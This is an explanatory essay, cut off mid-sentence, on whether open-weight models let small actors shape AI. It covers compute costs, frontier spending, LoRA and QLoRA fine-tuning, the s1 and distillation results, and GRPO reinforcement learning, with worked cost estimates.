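# Whether open-weight models let small actors shape AI without frontier-scale capital

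## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and Nvidia in the United States have all released models this way. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights and customers use the model through an app or a paid programming interface (API).

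Only a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest general capability of the time, can afford to train a leading model from scratch. Adapting a model someone else has released costs far less. People disagree about whether this gives small actors any influence over how AI develops. A small actor is a person, university group, non-profit or firm that cannot afford a frontier training run.

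### The sceptical argument

The case against small actors comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Capability comes from compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model.
2. Frontier compute costs billions of dollars.
3. Influence on AI's direction requires frontier capability.
4. So only actors with billions have influence.

Concern about unequal access to computing power predates ChatGPT. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, found that large firms and elite universities had crowded out others at major AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012. They called the gap in access to computing power the "compute divide". *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) drew on a dataset of 650 models and found that academic teams without industry partners had become scarcer in the most compute-intensive research, especially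 on large general-purpose models. It predicted that academia would play a smaller role in both scrutinising and improving such models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which compute makes better models, better models bring customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. According to the paper, groups outside this loop may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems, though they can still study efficient methods, smaller models and applications.

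Premise 1 is mostly right. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, attributes "much of the progress in AI so far" to compute scaling. But some of the money spent on compute buys knowledge that others can acquire for less. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other exploration, much of which a follower who learns what worked could in theory skip. If so, followers should spend a larger share on final runs, but the evidence is mixed. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, compared with 9.6% at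 OpenAI. With only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the matter inconclusive.

Premise 2 still holds, because open weights don't make a frontier training run cheaper. They only let people use the resulting model without having paid to train it.

In premise 3, "requires frontier capability" could mean two things. It could mean that an actor must have produced a frontier model. The conclusion then follows, but the premise looks doubtful, since someone who finds a flaw in a model, or a cheaper way to train one, might change what the large developers do next without ever having trained a large model. It could also mean that an actor only needs to use a frontier model. That is easier to believe, but the conclusion no longer follows, because someone else may have paid to train the model. Open weights provide roughly this kind of access, at slightly below frontier quality.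 TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an Epoch estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

A sceptic can object that small actors who use open weights depend on whoever releases them, and that using a model for one's own purposes is very different from influencing AI. The strength of this objection depends on what "influence" means and on which parts of making a model are open to small actors.

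### How developers make a model, and what the weights add

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

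The developer then deploys the model, usually inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks without changing its weights. In a coding assistant, for example, the model proposes an edit, and the scaffold runs the tests and sends any error messages back so the model can try again.

A paid interface is enough for building a scaffold, because a scaffold only needs to send text and get text back. Users can change the model through that interface only if the seller offers fine-tuning, and then only on the seller's terms. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), users with a locally hosted copy can keep the same version for as long as they like, avoid depending on an outside service, keep sensitive data in-house and fine-tune without restriction. Researchers can also inspect the numbers the model computes on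 the way to an answer, which an ordinary API does not expose. The drawback is that nobody can monitor what a malicious user does with a local copy.

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free to download. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each. That is $200,000 before servers, or about $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $15 per million tokens of output. For someone with a few thousand questions, hosting Llama was far more expensive than paying for Claude. Renting chips by the hour or using a smaller model reduces the cost. A version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer.

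Open weights also provide less than open source, although people use the terms interchangeably. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Kate Clark and Sam Schechner reserve "open-source" for models that come with training code and data as well as weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that this fuller openness is uncommon. Someone with only the weights can change how a model behaves, but cannot rerun the original training with different data and will struggle to trace a particular behaviour to its source. Licences also determine what people may do with the weights. Alibaba limited some variants of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 models to research, then released Qwen3 in 2025 on terms that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

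"Base model" is also ambiguous. Many researchers use it for a model that has had only pretraining. When Meinhardt and colleagues count derivative models by "base model", they mean whatever model the adapter started from, which may already have had a great deal of post-training. The wider sense suits questions of cost, because an adapter who starts from a finished chat model benefits from money already spent on both pretraining and post-training. A model that has had only pretraining can be called a "pretrained-only checkpoint".

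### What the frontier spends

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it sells shares to the American public, on October 26, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs reached $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same period in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the next quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. The figure for all of 2023 was $433 million. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has also committed $417 billion to future capacity under agreements lasting one to twenty years.

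OpenAI's spending is on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Its total research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

None of these totals is the price of a single model. The compute figures include serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If the same split held in 2026, research and training would account for about $25 billion. A single training run costs much less. An older projection from Epoch AI had the largest runs passing $1 billion by 2027. So "billions" describes the annual cost of staying at the frontier better than the cost of one training run. This doesn't weaken the sceptic's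 argument, since no small actor can afford either sum.

### A ladder of budgets

Denain and Wu convert compute into dollars with a formula that works at any scale:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

FLOP is the count of arithmetic operations, a GPU is the type of chip that does them, and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. The estimates use a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning (RL), where the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, so a dollar buys fewer operations. At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, $300 pays for about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations on the reference chip.

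The GPU-hours below are calculated from the same price range. The actors on the lower rungs are typical cases, and the named companies are real.

| Budget | What it buys | Who stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of dollars | 100 to 200 GPU-hours for $300 | A student or hobbyist |
| Tens of thousands | 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours for $30,000, or one H100 outright | A university group, a small non-profit |
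| Millions | 1 to 2 million GPU-hours for $3 million | A funded start-up, a large research institute |
| Tens of millions | One pretraining run on 2,048 newer chips for 33 days | Arcee AI |
| Hundreds of millions | About a year of research and development compute for a developer behind the frontier | MiniMax ($141 million), Z.ai ($216 million) |
| Billions | Frontier research, training and serving | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI |

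Arcee, a San Francisco start-up of about 30 people, is an example of a developer spending tens of millions of dollars. It bet much of its remaining cash on a model called Trinity Large, with a budget of roughly $20 million. The training run succeeded, but Clark and Schechner report that the model is still much smaller than the top ones and trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's on many benchmarks. For comparison, the smallest of the five frontier developers Epoch counts, SpaceXAI, had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate.

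The GPU-hours in the table leave out salaries, data and failed attempts. At all three companies that Denain and Wu examined, most compute spending went to things other than the final training run, and small projects probably have some of this extra spending too. A published price for "training the model" therefore probably understates the full cost. Arcee and a student with $300 both count as small actors, so a claim that small actors can do something means very little unless it states a budget.

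### What would count as influence

A small actor might do any of three things, and they differ a lot in how much they would trouble the sceptic.

A small actor might build a system for its own users. The evidence is that the system exists and people use it. A sceptic will say this barely counts as shaping AI, which seems fair for AI as a whole, though the system may still matter to its users.

It might change what other people use. The evidence for this is market share, downloads or derivative models, and the answer can depend on which measure is used. TechCentral.ie reports that at Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Counts of derivative models are even weaker evidence, because they count uploads, and an upload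 may have no users. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Chinese models in September 2025.

A small actor's work might also change what frontier developers do. The test for this is uptake by the frontier, meaning a documented change in what a frontier developer builds, measures or sells that traces to outside work. For example, TechCentral.ie also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of what it had been. Cheap open models are an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, and most of the companies behind the leading open models have far more money than a small actor. A price cut would count as uptake only with evidence that ties it to something a small actor did.

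Capability, meaning how well a system performs, is also distinct from direction, meaning what people build it to do and for whom. Arcee tried to raise capability with Trinity Large, which it meant to be the strongest open-weight model it could make. In July 2026 it joined the US Energy Department to build a model for scientific research, which is a choice of direction however well the model eventually scores. Neither project is evidence that a frontier developer changed course. A group can also change direction without raising capability. For example, fine-tuning a model for speakers of a neglected language may change whom AI serves and add nothing to the best score on any benchmark. Beating the frontier on some test for three months, by contrast, may change nothing that lasts.

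Each route a small actor might take raises three questions. The first is how much it costs, counting the actor's own spending but not what the maker of the base model paid. The second is whether it needed open weights, or whether a paid interface or a small model trained from scratch would have worked as well. The third is whether it led any frontier developer to change its practices. The best evidence of such influence is a developer's own account of adopting a method or a test, and a change that merely came afterwards is poor evidence. But frontier developers publish little about how they train, and one that quietly copied an outside idea would leave no record, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence against influence.

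## Fine-tuning: how it works and what it costs

Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to change a model's weights. Chip time for a small job costs about a dollar, though the other expenses add up to more. The result depends heavily on what the base model could already do.

### Training on examples

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a prompt and a good response. Software splits both into tokens. At each position in the response, the model takes in everything before it and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next in the example. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The training program then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then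 moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining, except that the loss is usually computed only on the response, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems. They went through the whole set five times in batches of 16, updating the weights after each batch, for a total of 315 updates.

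The first obstacle for a small actor is memory. Ordinary fine-tuning has to store the weights, a gradient for each weight and, with the usual optimiser, two running averages for each weight. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA at more than 780 GB. An H100 chip holds 80 GB, so the job needs at least ten, which cost about $250,000 at early-2025 prices.

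### LoRA

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Each one multiplies a list of numbers coming in to produce another list going out. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to add to it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who were at Microsoft, built the correction by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model then uses

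W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank, r, and normally keeps it small. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by r lets the user change the rank without searching for a new learning rate. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly like its base.

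Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size, at rank 16:

- W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, all frozen.
- B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers.
- A holds 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers.
- Training changes 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the size of W.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters trained for each layer as the rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. The correction to the layer is BA, the product of two smaller matrices, so it can't be just any matrix. At rank 16, its entire effect on the layer's output has to pass through 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only a simple change of this kind, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model.

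The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB because it only holds B and A. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original.

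### What QLoRA adds

LoRA still has to keep the frozen weights in memory. At the usual 16 bits per number, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up 130 GB before training starts. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each and kept only the adapters (B and A) at 16 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve centred on zero, so QLoRA packs its 16 values more densely near zero, which lets each one represent a similar share of the weights. It handles the weights in blocks of 64, each with its own scaling constant, and then compresses the constants too, which saves about another 3 GB on the 65-billion-parameter model. Whenever a layer runs, the software expands its weights back to 16 bits, does the multiplication, and passes the gradient through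 to the adapters, leaving the compressed weights unchanged.

With these savings, the 65-billion-parameter model fits on one 48 GB card. Fine-tuning the largest chatbot in the paper took 24 hours on a single card, which would cost $36 to $72 even at Denain and Wu's rental prices for an H100. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality compared with ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning, as long as every layer had adapters. But most of their direct comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the evidence at 65 billion is less direct.

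### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

LoRA's low price would matter less if it produced noticeably worse models. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more carefully than earlier work had. Its experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and two public datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. It searched for the best learning rate in every setting, because a badly chosen rate can make either method look worse than it is.

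On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. This held only with adapters on all the layers, especially those that contain most of the parameters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which let the model combine information from different places in a text, and many later users did the same. In the new tests, attention-only LoRA did clearly worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so someone who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning could easily conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

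LoRA fell short when the dataset was too big for the adapter. The model kept learning, but it learned less from each further example. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when each update used many examples, and raising the rank didn't help.

Figures from Thinking Machines allow a rough check of whether a dataset will fit in a LoRA adapter. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a training text contains at most about 1 bit per token. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank 1 adapter has about 3 million trainable parameters, so a rank 16 adapter has about 48 million and can hold about 96 million bits. A fine-tuning dataset of 10 million tokens needs at most about 10 million bits and fits easily. A pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens would exceed the adapter's capacity by a factor of more than 150,000. Both conversion rates are crude, but the gap is so wide that their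 imprecision hardly matters.

Thinking Machines has a stake in this result because it offers an API for fine-tuning open models, described in Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security*. mlsquare's code repository *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* independently reports the same match on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its supervised training used only 6,400 examples, however, so it confirms the result for small datasets but doesn't test the point where LoRA starts to fail.

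### The price of a small job

For each token, training uses every weight in three multiplications with an addition, one on the way forward and two on the way back. Each of these counts as two operations, which gives the standard rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5 million times as much. LoRA skips most of the third multiplication, and Thinking Machines calculates that it needs slightly more than two-thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning.

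An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, the 8-billion-parameter job takes about 32 minutes on one chip, which costs $1.08 at $2 an hour. Across the full range of prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu use, the cost ranges from about 60 cents to $2.70. Even if rental prices tripled, the job would cost less than $10.

The s1 project shows that these assumptions are realistic. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4.7 million tokens for five passes, which takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues report that training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is just under 7 GPU-hours, which costs about $14, and implies a utilisation of roughly 18%.

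The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out most of what a project spends. s1 is a useful example because its paper describes much of the surrounding work.

Before settling on 1,000 examples, the team collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model write a solution to each. The solutions averaged about 3,600 tokens of reasoning, for a total of about 212 million. The paper doesn't give a price for this step, but at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's early-2025 output price, the same volume would have cost about $3,200, more than 200 times the cost of the final training run. The team also ran two Qwen models on the questions to see which were too easy, and used Claude to grade the attempts.

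The project's cost also includes runs that didn't produce the released model. To test whether 1,000 examples were enough, the team trained on all 59,000, which took 394 GPU-hours, or about $790. It also trained on several other selections of 1,000. A project that failed a few times before succeeding would have a similar bill.

Testing a fine-tuned model adds to the compute needed. A reasoning model like s1 generates about 7,000 tokens for each hard maths problem. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) averages its scores over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. If each attempt were as long as s1's, a single test would take about 6.7 million tokens, more than s1's training set contains.

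Salaries probably cost more than all of this. One week of an engineer's pay in the United States exceeds the cost of s1's final run and its big comparison run combined. Serving the model to users also costs money. Renting one chip at $2 an hour for a full year costs $17,520. A group can reduce that cost by running many LoRA adapters on one server with a shared base model.

A realistic budget for a small fine-tuning project ranges from a few hundred dollars for a student who reuses public data to tens of thousands for a group that creates its own data and serves the model.

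### What 1,000 examples did

Muennighoff and colleagues, the team behind s1, came from Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI. OpenAI had recently shown with its o1 models that a model can answer harder questions if it first writes a long chain of reasoning, but OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained them. The s1 team wanted the simplest method that would produce the same behaviour.

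The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had already been through post-training. The reasoning traces, the written-out working that the model learned to imitate, came from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking through its API. To choose the 1,000 examples, the team removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subjects with a preference for long traces. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems, the model scored 50.0% after training on the selected examples and 36.7% after training on a random 1,000. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, too close to the selected set's score to distinguish the difference from chance.

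The team added a trick at answering time, which they call budget forcing. When the model tries to finish its reasoning, the software blocks it and inserts the word "Wait", and the model often goes back and checks its work. These are the main scores, in per cent, as Muennighoff and colleagues report them:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
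| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The paper's headline claim is that s1 beat o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%, which is a relative figure. On AIME, the lead was 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems out of 30, and scores on this test vary widely between single runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that another fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored between 60% and 80% across dozens of runs. That model's score appears as 72.6% in one place in the s1 paper and 58.3% in another. A lead of three or four problems is therefore weak evidence that s1 is better than o1-preview.

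The evidence that s1 improved on its base model is stronger. It scored higher on all three tests, and on MATH500, which has 500 problems, the error rate fell from 16% to 7.4%. But s1 was still far behind o1, and on the science questions it was 14 points behind even o1-preview.

A week after the release, the team replaced the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek's R1 for the same 1,000 questions. Without budget forcing, the new version, s1.1, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7% for the original. The student model was also the same, so the choice of teacher seems to matter a lot, even allowing for the noise.

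Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so few examples can do so much because the model already had the ability to reason. Pretraining had exposed it to huge amounts of reasoning, and in their view fine-tuning "just activates" that ability. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct, which fits this explanation. Errors in almost half the examples ought to hurt a model that was learning mathematical facts from them, but might not hurt one that was learning to work at length and check itself.

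### The objection from 2023

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or imitation when the other model is closed and only its answers are available. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on text from ChatGPT and claimed that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Dettmers and colleagues reported that their largest chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on one popular benchmark, but warned that such chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy.

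Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) challenged these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The Berkeley group trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT material, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

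However, on tests with right and wrong answers, covering factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it.

The raters had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the imitator 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident tone but not its knowledge, which is arguably worse than learning neither. They also produced less toxic text because they copied its habit of declining some requests.

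Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to use the capabilities it already has. Broadly matching ChatGPT through imitation would require a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They also thought that training on facts the base model doesn't know could backfire, because it rewards the model for guessing.

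One of their experiments did work, showing that copying one narrow skill was feasible even in 2023. They had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, which closed well over half of the gap.

### What later distillation changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it trained largely by reward, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. The smaller models started from open-weight Qwen and Llama models and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). s1 came out at about the same time, so DeepSeek can't have taken the idea from it.

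The gains in mathematics were much too large for style to explain. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of the distilled model on the 2026 AIME, which took place a year after the model's release, so its training data can't have contained the problems. It scored 43.1%, while its base, a pretrained-only checkpoint, scored 0.2%. Some of that gap may come from the base model's trouble presenting an answer at all. A fairer comparison is an ordinary chat model of the same size from Alibaba, which scored 5.4%.

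Small datasets can do this as well. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports that fine-tuning on 920 examples from R1 raised a pretrained-only 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.8% to 61.2%, averaged over 32 attempts, and its score on the 2025 AIME from 8.3% to 50.0%. The averaging removes much of the noise that affects s1's scores. Using only supervised fine-tuning, *DeepDistill* (2025) produced a 72-billion-parameter model that scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, almost matching R1's 79.8%.

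The strong version of the 2023 objection, that imitation copies style and little else, is therefore wrong for mathematics. Base models had become much better by then. Thinking Machines avoided Alibaba's Qwen models in some experiments because, it notes, Alibaba had pretrained them on data that improves their maths. The training examples also now included the teacher's working as well as its answers. Finally, the target was narrow, and imitation had already succeeded on narrow targets in 2023. None of these studies isolates the effect of any one factor, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the better results.

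A weaker version of the objection still holds. A student model can seemingly learn to reason like its teacher from a modest number of examples, but much of the student's knowledge of chemistry or physics seems to depend on its base model. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, R1 scores 71.5%. The models DeepSeek distilled from the same 800,000 examples score 59.1% at 14 billion parameters, 62.1% at 32 billion and 65.2% at 70 billion. *DeepDistill*'s 72-billion-parameter model, which matched R1 in mathematics, scores 65.7%. The pattern isn't clean, because GPQA tests reasoning as well as knowledge and *DeepDistill*'s smaller model did slightly better than its larger one.

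Developing the teacher model also costs money, though someone else usually pays. DeepSeek puts its compute for R1 at $294,000, including $10,000 for creating training data but excluding the pretraining of its base model. Someone who already had those 800,000 examples could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on them for much less, between $4,000 and $7,000 in chip time if the examples are about as long as those in s1. But a small actor needs a teacher whose reasoning is visible, and the teacher's owner may object. Gudibande and colleagues also point out that the teacher's ability roughly limits the student's.

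### What the base model has to supply

The evidence does not fully support the claim that fine-tuning only "activates" existing ability, if that means the base model could already solve the problems but did so unreliably. In that case, letting it try several times should make up the difference. Given eight attempts per problem, the pretrained-only Qwen checkpoint solved 46.9% of the 2024 AIME at least once, nearly three times its average on a single attempt, so it did have a good deal of hidden ability. But the version trained on 920 examples did better than that with one attempt. Similarly, when Muennighoff and colleagues let their base model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it never caught up with s1.

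The other reading is that the base model already had the separate skills, such as algebra, checking a result or trying another approach, and fine-tuning taught it to string them together over thousands of tokens. This fits both results and explains why a thousand examples can be enough, since the model has only one general habit to learn. On this reading, fine-tuning creates abilities that nobody could get out of the base model before, but it builds them from skills the model learned in pretraining.

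A small actor needs to work out whether its project requires new behaviour or new knowledge. If a legal charity wants a model to answer in a fixed format, in plain language and with the cautions its lawyers insist on, it needs new behaviour, and a few thousand examples and a LoRA adapter will probably be enough. If it wants the model to answer questions about the case law of a small country that barely features in the pretraining data, those examples will mostly teach the model to sound confident. The charity could instead train an 8-billion-parameter model directly on ten billion tokens of case law, if that much exists, which would take 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $1,100 of chip time. That is too much text for a rank-16 adapter, so the charity would have to use full fine-tuning or a much higher rank. Collecting and cleaning the documents would cost far more than the chip time.

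## Reinforcement learning on an open-weight model

Fine-tuning requires good example answers written by a person or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own answers, which is often much easier to get. Developers can check a maths answer against the known solution, for example, or run tests on a piece of code. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning takes far more chip time than fine-tuning because the model has to generate all its own training material.

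### GRPO, step by step

Most open projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek later used it to train R1. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
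3. The software turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The updated model writes new attempts at new problems.

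Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4] = 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right attempt would have got only 0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one.

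If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the training problems have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always. The choice of base model matters so much partly because a weak model may never solve any of the hard problems.

Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. The first compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and ignores further gains once the ratio leaves a set range. With the common limit of 20%, if a token in a successful attempt started at a probability of 10%, that attempt stops reinforcing it once it reaches 12%. The second limit is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though some later recipes leave this penalty out.

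GRPO suits small budgets because it needs less memory than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so an attempt that reaches the right answer also reinforces any mistakes it contains. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts. Each attempt also provides little information, about one bit if the only result is right or wrong, so even a tiny LoRA adapter has room for what the model learns. Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter could match full fine-tuning in RL. An adapter saves memory, but the model still has to write just as many attempts, which account for much of the cost.

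### What a few thousand dollars buys

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley published TinyZero, which reproduced the basic effect for less than $30. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and began trying options and checking them.

DeepScaleR (Luo, Tan et al., 2025) was a more serious attempt by another Berkeley group. The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the smallest that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems. To save money, they limited the model's attempts to 8,000 tokens at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 as the model improved. Training took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100, and cost about $4,500. The group estimated that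 training at full length from the start would have taken around 70,000 GPU-hours.

The model's score on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, a large gain for $4,500. The team announced that it had passed OpenAI's o1-preview, using a score of 40% for that model. The s1 paper lists o1-preview at 44.6%, which is slightly higher than the team's result. The $4,500 also excludes what DeepSeek had already spent using R1's output to teach the starting model to reason at length.

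### The reward sets the direction

In mathematics, there is little room to disagree about what to reward. For most uses of AI, someone has to decide what counts as a good result, and training then makes the model better at that and possibly worse at something else. Making this decision costs almost nothing, so it is one of the more direct ways for a small group to change what AI does.

Developers commonly train chat assistants on ratings of single replies. This favours an immediate, complete answer, even when the request is vague and one clarifying question would have prevented several rounds of corrections. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply for how the rest of the conversation turned out.

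To score a reply, their software plays the conversation forward. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini acts as a user with a particular goal in mind, and the two models exchange a few more turns. The software then scores the whole conversation:

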